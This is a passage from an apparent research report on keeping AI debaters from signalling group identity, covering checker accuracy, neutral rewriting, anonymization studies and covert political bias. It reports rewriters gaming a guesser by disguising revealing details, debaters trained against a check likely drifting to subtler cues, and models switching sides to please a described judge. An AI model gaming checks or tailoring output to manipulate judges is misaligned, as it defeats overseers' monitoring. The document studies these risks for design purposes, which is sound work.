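A more practical answer is to check the flagged turns a second time. In the example with 2% violations, the check flags only 68 of the 1,000 turns, so a person could review the quoted words in all of them. A second AI check with the same accuracy would raise precision to about 88%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's.

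In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), eight AI personas and two people judged whether groups of texts expressed a disinformation narrative. On this basic question, the personas agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. But in one test, people picked out 76 narratives that did not fit the existing list of types, and the personas unanimously recognised only 12 of them. Adding more AI judges may therefore repeat a shared mistake instead of correcting it, particularly for claims that nobody foresaw when writing the categories.

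### Guessing who is speaking

Another check is to have a person or a model guess the speaker's group from the text. If the guesses are no better than chance, the text probably reveals little about the group. This method covers hints that no list of violations includes.

An AI debater belongs to no group, so readers' guesses about its identity can't be scored unless the experimenter assigns it one. The experimenter can secretly tell half of the debaters to adopt a conservative persona and half a liberal one, and give them all the same side and the same rule. Readers then guess which persona wrote each turn, and would be right 50% of the time by chance. The side must be the same for all debaters because otherwise readers could guess the persona from the position it defends.

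For debaters without a persona, the experimenter can ask two groups of readers to guess the speaker's party. The first group learns only that the speaker argues for closing the bases, and the second reads the full argument. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second guess "Republican", the text suggests that party more strongly than the position alone does. The cause could be a forbidden hint or a legitimate argument about wasted taxes, so the result justifies reading the text but not penalising the debater.

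At least one debate study has collected participants' guesses about each other's identities. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people act as debaters and judges in arguments about science-fiction stories, and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Their platform hid participants' names until each person had filled in a feedback form, which included a question about whether they knew or could guess who else had taken part. The published analysis covers the judges' accuracy, confidence and mistakes, but not how often these guesses were right.

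Those results would have limited value here anyway. The participants were identifying individual colleagues, and many of them worked at the same scheduled times, so they might have known who was online. Asking whether someone "knows or can guess" also doesn't separate that knowledge from guesses based on the writing. A test for debate would need to use readers who have never met the debaters and ask them about groups rather than individuals.

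The test would also need to be large. With 200 turns, readers have to identify the persona correctly in about 57% of them before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If nine turns in ten contain no clues, but readers identify the persona in the tenth with 90% accuracy, their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90%, or 54%. A 200-turn test would usually miss this, and an experimenter would need about 1,200 turns for an 80% chance of detecting it. Looking for individual turns on which many readers agree would be more efficient.

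Passing the test shows only that these readers could not tell the personas apart. A retired sergeant may recognise a phrase that means nothing to a crowdworker or a language model, so some readers should come from the group that will judge the debates. A debater that wrote "as a veteran" under both personas would also pass, because the phrase would not distinguish them. The test can supplement a check for explicit claims but not replace it.

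A failed test also doesn't prove that a debater broke the rule. Readers use unreliable clues, and *I understand your perspective* (2026) cites earlier research in which people took first-person pronouns and family topics as signs of a human author. If most readers share such a stereotype, they may picture the same speaker even though the debater has claimed nothing. The debater has hardly broken the rule in that case, although the stereotype can still affect a verdict.

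### Who gets the false alarms?

A check can be accurate on average and still affect the two sides differently. In *MATCHA*, false alarms mostly came from carers' posts and educational posts, which discussed a condition the writer didn't have. Similarly, when Jaidka and Ahmed used a model to label cognitive biases, it at first flagged comments that only described someone else's bias. After they added explicit exclusions and a few examples, the model agreed with two human annotators on about 95% of cases. They treat this figure as an upper limit because they had used the same 400 cases to find the problems.

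In debates, the equivalent mistake is to flag a debater for claiming to be a veteran when it only wrote about veterans. This would hurt some sides more than others. In the debate on compensation for Black veterans, for example, the "yes" side can hardly avoid writing about them, while the "no" side can talk mostly about cost. Suppose the check wrongly flags 8% of clean "yes" turns and 3% of clean "no" turns. If each debater has three turns and forfeits at the first flag, 22% of honest "yes" debaters would lose automatically, compared with 9% of honest "no" debaters. The check's specificity, averaged across the two sides, would still be 94.5%.

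Dialect could cause similar problems. An AI debater usually writes standard English, but it may quote a witness who doesn't, and the model checking the text could misread the quotation and attribute the witness's "we" to the debater. No one seems to have published measurements of this problem for identity claims, or of differences between political parties.

The nearest evidence is *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), in which language models labelled Bengali social media posts. On average, they missed about 80% of the posts that people considered hateful and 75% of those considered sarcastic. The study did not run the same test in English, so the errors may have more to do with indirect language than with Bengali. Either cause would be a concern for debate, because a check that catches most identity claims in plain English might miss the same claim made in another dialect or as a joke.

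An experimenter can test for such gaps with matched pairs. The simplest way is to take clean turns and change only the group they mention, for example by replacing "the Republican platform backs this" with "the Democratic platform backs this". For dialect, native speakers can rewrite quoted testimony without changing its content. The experimenter then counts the turns that the check flags in only one version. If it flags 26 turns only in the Republican version and 6 only in the Democratic one, chance is a poor explanation, because a fair check would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

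Measuring how many violations the checks miss requires a separate test. If only 2% of turns break the rule, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 violations, too few to compare parties or dialects. The experimenter can plant more identity claims, such as "as a union organiser" and "as a small-business owner", in otherwise clean turns on both sides. But planted claims are probably more obvious than those a trained debater would make. People should therefore also read some unflagged turns, ideally from late in training and from debates the judge decided by a wide margin.

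The readers who set the standard can bias it. If they all share the same politics, they may notice "as an environmentalist" but overlook a phrase that signals membership of their own side. Recording readers' judgments separately by party would reveal this. Where readers keep disagreeing along party lines, the experimenter has no neutral answer to score the check against, and an automatic penalty would enforce one party's reading of the rule.

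## Does rewriting transcripts in a neutral style remove identity signals?

An automated check has to decide whether each turn breaks the identity-neutral rule, and readers may disagree about that along party lines. Neutral rewriting avoids this decision because a separate model restates every turn in the same plain style, whether or not it contains an identity claim, and the judge reads only the restatement. No published study seems to have tried this on AI debates. The closest research is on privacy, for people who want to post a text without revealing who wrote it. It suggests that rewriting weakens identity signals but doesn't erase them, and that it can damage an argument in ways the usual similarity scores don't detect.

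### How the pipeline works

The debater writes its turn, and a rewriter with no stake in the debate restates it. A comparison step then lists the claims, figures, sources and concessions in the original and checks that the restatement includes each one and adds nothing. If the check fails, the rewriter tries again. The opponent should also reply to the restatement rather than the original, since a reply such as "my opponent never served in the army" would bring the identity claim back.

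Here is an invented turn from the "yes" side of the debate about military bases:

> As a veteran and lifelong conservative, I've watched us heat barracks nobody sleeps in. Folks, the army's own audit puts the bill at $40 million a year. A 2019 review found that two of the last three bases to close had new employers within five years. Not every town will be that lucky, but we can't keep paying to house ghosts.

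The rewriter might turn it into this:

> The army heats barracks that nobody uses. Its own audit puts the cost at $40 million a year. A 2019 review found that two of the last three bases to close had new employers within five years. Some towns may not recover this way, but the army should stop paying for unused buildings.

The rewrite removes the identity claims. It also drops "folks" and the ghosts, which makes the text somewhat less vivid. It keeps both sources and the concession about unlucky towns, which a careless rewriter might have cut as a digression.

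The first sentence, though, drops the speaker's claim to have seen the empty barracks. This turns an invented memory into a flat statement of fact, which a judge may trust more. That does no harm here if the audit confirms that the barracks are empty. If nothing confirms it, the restatement should add that the debater gives no source.

The result depends heavily on the rewriter's instructions. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to change as little as possible, to generalise and to invent nothing. For example, it rules out changing a husband and a dog to a partner and a cat. A debate prompt would also have to keep quotations unchanged, because a named veteran's words, for instance, are legitimate testimony.

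Just asking for neutrality probably isn't enough. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) had models rewrite 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as breaking its neutrality policy. Without the policy in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4 fixed 32.7% of the violations. It fixed 63.5% when the prompt included every rule from the policy, and 68.2% when it included only the rules that applied to the sentence. But the score for preserving factual content fell from 4.70 out of 5 without the policy to 4.13 with the applicable rules.

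Wikipedia's policy also requires balanced content, but a debater has to argue for one side. A model told only to "make this neutral" might soften "Congress should close the bases" into "some people favour closing the bases". The prompt should therefore include the three clauses of the identity rule and an instruction to keep the argument as one-sided as it was.

### What ordinary rewriting leaves behind

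In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured how much rewriting hides about an author. For political affiliation, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite floor speeches by 710 members of Congress, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Some prompts were simply "Rephrase the following text", and others asked for better grammar, more clarity or a more formal style.

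The researchers trained classifiers to predict a speaker's party, gender and age group from the original speeches, then applied the same classifiers to the rewritten versions. They scored the predictions by F1, which is roughly comparable to accuracy when the groups are balanced.

| Trait | Original speeches | Rewritten speeches | Random guessing | Above-chance signal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
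| Party | .664 | .591 | .490 | 58% |
| Gender | .694 | .623 | .495 | 64% |
| Age group | .351 | .260 | .244 | 15% |

The last column is the above-chance part of the second score divided by that of the first. For party, this is (.591 − .490) ÷ (.664 − .490), or about 58%. Rewriting removed nearly all of the signal for age but less than half of the signal for party. Republicans used more adverbs than Democrats both before and after rewriting, while a difference in words expressing anxiety disappeared.

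After rewriting, the classifiers' mistakes also leaned towards labelling speakers as Democrats (d = 1.35), older (d = 1.09) and male (d = 0.37). Cohen's *d* measures a difference in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 count as large. Here it compares how many labels flipped in each direction across many training runs. The figure of 1.35 means that flips from Republican to Democrat far outnumbered the reverse. It doesn't measure how strongly Democratic any one speech sounded. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an earlier comparison with a similar result, in which AI-written text resembled the language of Democratic legislators more than that of Republicans.

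With this lean, the surviving signal could be larger than 58%, because Sourati and colleagues never retrained their classifiers on rewritten text. Suppose a classifier scores speeches from 0 to 100, with Republicans averaging 60 and Democrats 40, and labels anything above 50 as Republican. If rewriting lowers every score by 15 points, the averages become 45 and 25. The classifier will now label most speakers Democrats and its F1 will drop, although the two parties are as far apart as before. A classifier with a cutoff of 35 would do as well as the original did before rewriting.

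But some of that signal may come from the speakers' positions rather than their style, and a rewriter that preserves the argument has to keep those positions. The table doesn't show how much of the signal comes from each.

Other features of the study make it weaker evidence about debate. The models are several generations old, and the prompts asked them to polish the text, not to remove signs of identity, so nothing in the prompts called for deleting a phrase like "as a veteran". The original texts were by people with their own ways of writing, whereas an AI debater already writes much like the rewriter. Rewriting its turns might therefore change the style less, and most of the benefit would have to come from removing identity claims.

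Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, tested prompts meant to hide the author of a text. Classifiers trying to identify which of ten bloggers had written a post scored 66.5 out of 100 on the originals, 36.6 after plain paraphrasing and 24.1 after paraphrasing with an instruction to use a neutral style. The instruction lowered the score considerably even though the rewriter, Llama 3.2 3B, was a small model.

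Khan and colleagues also retrained a guesser on rewritten text, which Sourati and colleagues had not done. On restaurant-style online reviews by nine authors, a version of the method that describes each author's habits to the rewriter cut the guesser's score from 76.8 to 20.8. Retraining raised the score to about 35, recovering a quarter of the drop. Recognising one author is a different task from guessing a party, but a judge who reads dozens of restated debates may also learn to spot the remaining clues. An experimenter should therefore test the rewriter against guessers who have practised on rewritten text.

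### Rewriting until the guesses fail

A stronger method uses a model's guesses about the author to guide the rewriting. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess the author's traits from a text and explain its reasoning. A second model then edited the passages on which those guesses were based. The first model guessed again from the new version alone, and the cycle repeated until that model could infer nothing or a set number of rounds had passed.

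This can catch clues that contain no identity claim. In one of their examples, the author mentions walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the shark was part of the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, so a model can work out where the author lived. The line about hearing the heating run in an empty barracks similarly reveals a supposed past.

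Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles with eight kinds of trait, including age, occupation and location. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the known traits correctly from the original comments. After Microsoft's commercial tool had masked names and similar details, GPT-4 still guessed 66.3% correctly. Three rounds of guessing and rewriting lowered this to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%.

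Much of the effect came from the guesses. GPT-4 hid less in five rounds of rewriting without them than in two rounds with them. A dedicated paraphrasing model barely helped.

The texts lost some of their original meaning with each round of rewriting. Fifty participants rated how well the rewritten texts preserved that meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Readability stayed at about 0.9 throughout, so a debate judge who saw only the final text would have little sign that anything was missing.

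Later work has mostly tried to improve this trade-off. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives the rewriter a list of the most revealing words as well as the guesser's chain of reasoning. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trained one small model to rewrite texts and check its own work. But *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that guess-and-rewrite loops running on small models are prone to "utility collapse", where the text stops being useful.

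*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compared how well several rewriters protected privacy, using 723 synthetic comments. A separate model, GLM-5, guessed the traits and scored how well the rewrites preserved the meaning. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) is relevant to a different problem, the rewriter's politics, discussed below.

| Rewriter | Traits guessed correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
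|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, with guesses | 45.4% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with guesses | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| Their own small model, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| The same model, most private setting | 19.5% | 0.42 |

Each row of the table hides more of the writer's identity than the row above it but preserves less of the original meaning. A user who wants privacy might accept a score of 0.61, since an approximate version of a casual comment is often good enough. This is a bigger problem for a debate judge, who has to decide whether an argument is right, because an approximate rewrite may change the argument being judged.

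Using this loop in a debate would also require changes. Neither study included political views among its traits, and Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say their model would need retraining to cover them. An AI debater also has no true party to check the guess against, so the experimenter has to use the guesser's confidence to decide when to stop the loop.

A sensible baseline is the guesser's confidence when it knows only the debater's side, as in the earlier test with two groups of readers. The rewriter should stop once the restatement lowers the guesser's confidence to that level.

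Even with the baseline, the loop could remove legitimate arguments, such as a complaint about wasted taxes. The comparison step therefore needs a veto, so that the rewriter can reword a claim but can't drop it to lower the guesser's confidence. Some signal will remain when the loop ends.

Staab and colleagues had a similar problem with stereotypes. In some texts, the rewriter had removed every mention of the author's sex, but the guesser still inferred it correctly from the topic, such as which lipstick to wear. They had the guesser label its inferences as based on either direct evidence or statistical likelihood. An experimenter could make the same distinction and rewrite only when the text contains direct evidence.

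A rewriter trained to remove identity signals can also learn shortcuts. In one variant, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised the rewriter only when the guesser was right. The rewriter learned to keep the revealing detail and disguise it just enough to mislead that guesser, but a stronger guesser could still identify it. They therefore penalised the rewriter for every confident guess, right or wrong. When they set no limit on length, the rewriter produced almost empty texts, which reveal nothing, so they required each rewrite to be between half and twice as long as the original. In a debate, an almost empty restatement would hide the speaker's identity but leave out the argument.

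### Does the argument survive?

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had several language models rewrite student essays and very short argumentative texts, then compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. Their prompts asked the models to improve the arguments, so the changes may be larger than a neutral rewriter would make. The most detailed results are for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

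The models shortened the longer texts, used longer words and often merged sentences. Llama's versions of the essays had on average between 2.5 and 8.9 fewer premises than the originals, depending on the set of essays. Premises were counted as sentences that a classifier labelled as support for a claim, so two premises merged into one sentence would count as one, and some of the drop reflects merging rather than loss. The classifier was also only 77% accurate. Still, if a debater's separate reasons end up in one long sentence, the judge may notice only the first.

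Rewriting raised automatic ratings of persuasiveness and coherence in nearly every case. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten text 79% of the time, though they agreed on only about 66% of the texts. But when the original cited sources, Llama sometimes added references that weren't in it. In a debate, that would give a debater evidence it never offered, and the opponent would waste a turn looking for it.

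*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also found changes in tone. When models edited essays about self-driving cars, they tended to present the subject more positively, and one edit removed the mention of the cars' drawbacks. Human editors usually changed the density of emotional words by less than 5%. Huber and Niklaus, who used essays from the same collection, found that the average tone moved slightly towards neutral. The two studies measured tone differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but an experimenter can't assume that a rewriter will preserve the strength of a criticism.

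Most studies check that meaning has survived with *cosine similarity*. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and the similarity of two texts with vectors **u** and **v** is

(**u** · **v**) ÷ (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In the study by Sourati and colleagues, 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of texts by hand and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3.

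Those results show that the rewritten texts were about the same things, but a much smaller change can make an argument fail. Changing "the closures will save money if the land sells" to "the closures will save money" keeps the topic and most of the words, but removes the condition that made the debater's claim defensible.

Khan and colleagues make a related point, that similarity can stay high when a rewrite drops names and specialist terms. They added a measure that gives rare words more weight:

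Σ IDF(*t*) *P*(*t*) log[*P*(*t*) ÷ *Q*(*t*)],

where *P*(*t*) and *Q*(*t*) are the frequencies of a word *t* before and after rewriting, and IDF(*t*) is larger for rarer words. This would help to catch a missing "$40 million". It would also penalise the rewriter for deleting "veteran", which it is supposed to do, and would hardly notice a missing "if" or "not", because those words are so common.

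Comparing individual claims is therefore a better test than any single score. The comparison has to be very accurate, because small losses add up. Suppose a turn contains a total of eight claims, figures and qualifications, and each has a 97% chance of surviving the rewrite. If the losses are independent, the chance that the whole turn survives is 0.97⁸, or about 78%. Over three such turns, the chance that the debater's case reaches the judge intact is only about 48%. The debater could help by reading the rewritten turn and objecting once if something is missing, as long as it has to quote the missing words from its original turn.

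Another option is to rewrite less. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that language models tend to scatter their edits across a text and change its meaning significantly. They trained a model to suggest edits to single sentences, which a person can accept or reject independently. In the invented turn above, the first edit would delete the opening claims and leave the audit and the review untouched. Separate edits are much easier to check, but the judge still sees any habits of style in the untouched sentences.

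### The rewriter's own slant

A rewriter has its own style, which readers may link with a party. In the work of Sourati and colleagues, the lean towards Democratic labels appeared with all three models. On other tasks, models lean in different directions. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* asked four models for neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports from centrist outlets and compared the summaries with left-wing and right-wing coverage of the same events. GPT's summaries leaned slightly left and Gemini's leaned right.

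*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles to summarise. A balanced model would produce about a third of each. The smaller Qwen2.5 models produced 44% to 54% left-leaning text, while Llama 3 models produced roughly 50% to 56% right-leaning text. Llama and Gemini therefore made speeches look more Democratic in one study and made news look more right-wing in others. The model versions and measures differed, but it would be unwise to infer a rewriter's slant in debates from its slant on another task.

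An experimenter can directly measure whether rewriting removes identity signals. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which a model compares a text with a strongly left-wing example (1) and a strongly right-wing one (5). Raters could use this scale to score each turn before and after rewriting. If "yes" turns move on average from 4.5 to 3.8 and "no" turns from 1.5 to 2.2, both sides have moved 0.7 points towards the centre. If the "no" turns moved only to 1.6, the rewriter would be weakening the "yes" side's case while leaving the "no" side's almost unchanged.

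The best protection against a general slant is to use the same rewriter for both sides. Let *x*(A) and *x*(B) be how far right each debater sounds. Suppose that the rewriter moves every turn a fraction λ of the way towards its own style, which sits at *h*. The difference that the judge can still hear is then

(1 − λ)[*x*(A) − *x*(B)],

and *h* has dropped out. If each debater has its own rewriter, with styles at *h*(A) and *h*(B), the difference becomes

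(1 − λ)[*x*(A) − *x*(B)] + λ[*h*(A) − *h*(B)].

With λ = 0.8 and debaters at +2 and −2, one shared rewriter reduces the difference between them from 4 to 0.8. Separate rewriters for each debater, at +1 and −1, would leave a difference of 2.4. The shared rewriter should restate each turn without being told which answer the experimenter thinks is right. Choosing the rewriter at random from several models for each debate would also keep one model's slant from affecting all the results.

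The algebra only covers how the debaters sound. A shared rewriter can still affect the outcome by improving the arguments, because the weaker side has more room to improve. Say a judge would rate one debater's turn 8 out of 10 and the other's 5, and the rewriter moves each rating halfway to 9. The ratings become 8.5 and 7, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. The judge will then pick the weaker case more often, partly because of reasoning that its debater didn't supply.

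Huber and Niklaus's results are mixed on how likely a model is to repair a weak argument when rewriting it. For two of their models, rewriting increased the persuasiveness of the essays' second drafts more than that of the rougher first drafts. Llama did not repair a doubtful, poorly explained claim that confused GPS units could send self-driving cars down flights of stairs, and it seems to have improved the presentation more than the logic. Current models are much better at spotting a missing step, so they may also be more likely to fill it in.

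An experimenter can test whether the rewriter repairs faulty arguments by planting faults in otherwise sound turns, such as a missing premise or a figure that doesn't support the claim, and counting how many remain after rewriting. On questions with a known answer, the experimenter can also run the same debates with and without the rewriter. If the rewriter makes the judge less accurate in debates where neither debater has made an identity claim, it is doing harm unrelated to identity.

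## How can a debater signal identity without claiming one?

Readers associate some arguments with particular groups, whoever makes them, so a debater that never writes "as a veteran" may still sound like one to someone who served. A rewriter can't remove a signal that comes from the argument itself, because it can change only the wording. Whether anyone can detect a signal, or should try to prevent it, depends on where in the text it appears.

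### From the wording down to the position

The table sorts indirect signals by how deep in the argument they lie, using the debate about military bases.

| Where the signal sits | Example | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A term that one party prefers | A word list, or readers' guesses about the speaker |
| Moral framing | Closure as thrift, or as money for schools | A comparison of the reasons given to different judges |
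| Examples and authorities | A retired general, or a teachers' union | Counts of the kinds of source across many debates |
| Other people's testimony | A named veteran's words | A source check for invented witnesses, counts for selective quotation |
| The position itself | "Congress should close the bases" | Nothing in the text, though a survey can measure its link with a party |

Vocabulary is the easiest signal to remove, because another word can usually make the same point. "Estate tax" can replace "death tax" without changing the argument. But a rewriter won't catch everything. More than half of the party signal in congressional speeches remained after ordinary rewriting, though some of that probably came from the speakers' positions.

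Moral framing is the choice of which value an argument appeals to. Wasted taxes and school funding are different reasons for closing the bases, so a rewriter that preserves the argument must also preserve the framing. Neither reason breaks the identity-neutral rule, so a check of a single turn would not flag either one.

An experimenter can still use the uniform-neutrality test, changing only the description of the judge. Suppose a debater opens with an argument about waste in 70% of debates when its prompt describes a conservative judge, and in 40% when it describes a liberal one. About 40 debates with each description would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Such a difference would show that the debater tailors its reasons to the judge, which human advocates also do and the draft rule allows.

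Examples and authorities can be counted in the same way. A general and a teachers' union may both support the closures, and a debater can cite either accurately. The opponent can object if the source is wrong or irrelevant, but has little ground to object just because it appeals to the judge.

The draft rule requires a source for testimony, so a program can confirm that the witness exists and said the quoted words. But the program can't determine why the debater chose that witness over others. If a debater quotes mostly veterans to veteran judges but few veterans to other judges, it is probably borrowing an identity that it may not claim, even though each quotation would pass the check.

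### What the position alone reveals

Suppose that 80% of party A and 30% of party B hold a view, and that the parties are equal in size. Someone who knows nothing else about a speaker would put the chance that the speaker is an A at 50%. If the speaker argues for the view because they hold it, the chance becomes

P(A | view) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73.

Other clues in a text multiply the odds further. In this invented example, 60% of the As who hold the view give waste as their main reason, compared with 40% of the Bs. Among people who give that reason, As use a certain phrase twice as often as Bs.

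| What the judge has read | Odds that the speaker is an A | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The position | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| The position and the reason | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The position, the reason and the phrase | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Rewriting the phrase brings the judge back to 80%. To get back to 73%, the experimenter would have to dictate which reasons a debater may use. Getting below 73% without planting misleading clues would require hiding which side the debater is on, which would leave no debate to judge.

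Mutual information, used earlier to test a ban on every signal, splits in the same way. With *G* again the group that a reader assigns to the speaker, and the text *T* made up of a side *S*, reasons and evidence *R*, and wording *W*,

I(*G*; *T*) = I(*G*; *S*) + I(*G*; *R* | *S*) + I(*G*; *W* | *S*, *R*).

Neutral rewriting affects the last term. No rule about wording can reduce the first term, which is about 0.19 bits with the percentages above. One full bit would identify the speaker's party.

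A debater's position can signal a party, and the strength of that signal depends on the question. If 55% of one party and 45% of the other hold a view, hearing a debater argue for it raises a listener's estimate that the debater belongs to the first party from 50% to only 55%. An experimenter could survey people beforehand and favor questions with a weak party link, but a party cue also matters least on those questions.

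### When the judge knows that chance chose the sides

The calculation assumes that speakers argue for what they believe, but a debater with an assigned side does not. If a coin toss decides the sides, an A and a B would each argue for the view half of the time, so the likelihood ratio is one and the judge's estimate should stay at 50%. An AI debater also has no party for the judge to infer.

A debater's position can be a party cue even when the experimenter assigns the sides by coin toss. Most of party A wants the closures, so a judge who votes for A can think "this is what my party wants" without believing anything about the debater. It still makes sense to tell the judge about the coin toss, because a randomly assigned position is not evidence about the debater.

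An AI judge's verdicts can depend heavily on the position being argued. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates on 145 moral and opinion questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling pupil's cheating. Four models took turns arguing each side before Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers had told to stay objective. In repeated debates on the same question, the judge's verdicts agreed about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its verdicts. The study didn't look at parties, and its result could also mean that one answer usually had better arguments.

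An experimenter can roughly measure this lean by asking judges for a verdict before the debate starts. The lean needn't spoil a test of the rule, because random assignment gives debates with and without the rule the same mix of positions. But it does limit how much the rule can achieve, because removing "as a lifelong conservative" won't make a judge weigh the arguments if they would side with their party on reading the question alone.

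### Slant that appears only across many answers

A writer can say that a speech was well received but contained controversial claims, or give the same facts in the reverse order. Either order is defensible unless the writer consistently uses one for left-wing speakers and the other for right-wing ones. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, calls this pattern *covert political bias*.

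To measure it, the researchers paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. They asked each model to argue for and against both members of a pair. One AI judge compared the two answers for differences in framing, using a list of 38 techniques. Another scored how helpful each answer was, because a model that hedges about everything would otherwise look balanced.

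A score of 100% on the framing measure would mean that the judge found no asymmetry in any pair. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast did best with 47.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, and Grok 4.3 came last with 25.2%. GPT-5.5 was also the judge. AI judges disagree about how much asymmetry counts as bias, but the ranking held up with other judges, so it is more informative than the exact scores.

Those models were answering ordinary requests, whereas a debater has to argue one side, which makes slant even harder to see in a single turn. Suppose a debater adds a caveat to 60% of its quotations from party A's politicians and 50% of those from party B's. Every caveat may be accurate. The experimenter would need about 390 quotations from each party for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A training run could supply that many, but a study with forty debates probably couldn't.

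Even then, the experimenter has no particular turn to penalise. Penalising the whole batch would also penalise many turns with nothing wrong in them, so the debater would learn slowly. The consistency training avoided this problem by scoring each answer on its five-point scale from left to right and giving the highest reward to answers in the middle. With roughly 500 prompts for framing and 500 for helpfulness, it raised the small model Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% on the framing measure. In debate, the same reward would penalise a debater for arguing its side. A better target would be to argue as hard, and with as many caveats, for a left-wing position as for the matching right-wing one.

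A slant this faint won't tell a judge who is speaking, but presentation can move verdicts without revealing a group. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of human judges in which changing how one side argued moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, with the same underlying story evidence. A debater that loses reward for openly claiming an identity could drift towards differences of this kind.

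Some slant may come from the debater's own leanings. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they favoured. When they argued against their leanings, another model rated their arguments as clearer, and they attacked their opponents more. If a model's leanings follow party lines, its tone will too. Part of the persuasive advantage may come from the judge sharing the debaters' opinions. Having every model argue both sides of each question makes the difference measurable, and averaging over the two assignments keeps it from favouring one side overall.

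### A checker at chance

A debater's text can still signal the speaker's group after an experimenter has trained the debater against a program that guesses the group, even if that program ends up doing no better than chance. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed early on why this can happen.

They trained small neural networks on harmless tasks with tweets, such as predicting whether the emojis removed from a tweet were positive or negative. One part of the network, the encoder, turned each tweet into a list of numbers. A second network, the adversary, tried to guess the author's race, gender or age from those numbers, while training pushed the encoder to make it fail. (The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and the words in the tweets, so they partly reflected dialect.)

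The adversary's accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new guesser with the same design on the same data.

| Task and hidden trait | New guesser, ordinary training | New guesser, after training against an adversary | Above-chance signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
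| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

The encoder had learned to hide the information from the adversary it trained with, but another model could still recover much of it. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and they hid traits in lists of numbers rather than in text. Khan and colleagues have since found the same pattern in readable text by retraining a guesser on rewritten reviews. An experimenter who trains a debater against an automated check should therefore test the finished debater with human readers and with a new check trained on its output.

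### Keeping the judge's profile from the debaters

A debater can't tailor its signals to a judge it knows nothing about. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues asked each model the same question several times and in different words to find out which answer it favoured. They then described a judge who was likely to disagree and asked the model which side it would defend to win. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but they rarely switched when they were given no description.

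The study doesn't show that switching sides won more debates, because the actual judge never played the described character. Debaters with assigned sides can't switch, but they can still choose their reasons, sources and witnesses, so I expect some of the same adaptation in those choices.

Hiding the judge's profile from the debaters, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 study, has almost no downside. Debaters can't adjust their explanations to what the judge already understands, but the experimenter can describe the judge's expertise and leave out their politics.

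Training is a bigger problem. If the same judge decides every debate, the rewards gradually reveal what that judge likes, even though no prompt describes them. Drawing judges at random from different groups makes this less useful. Suppose a signal raises the chance of winning by *g* with judges from group A, who make up a share *a* of the pool, and lowers it by *l* with everyone else. It pays on average when

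*ag* > (1 − *a*)*l*.

If a signal gains as much with each member of group A as it loses with each member of the other group, it helps the debater whenever group A is the majority of the pool. The pool therefore has to be balanced, but even a balanced pool won't discourage a signal that pleases one group without annoying the other.

The benefit may also be small, since showing debaters the judge's persona barely changed accuracy in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

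### Telling judges that the text aims to persuade

Another approach is to warn the judge. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with an AI system that argued for a policy. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the on-screen notice differed.

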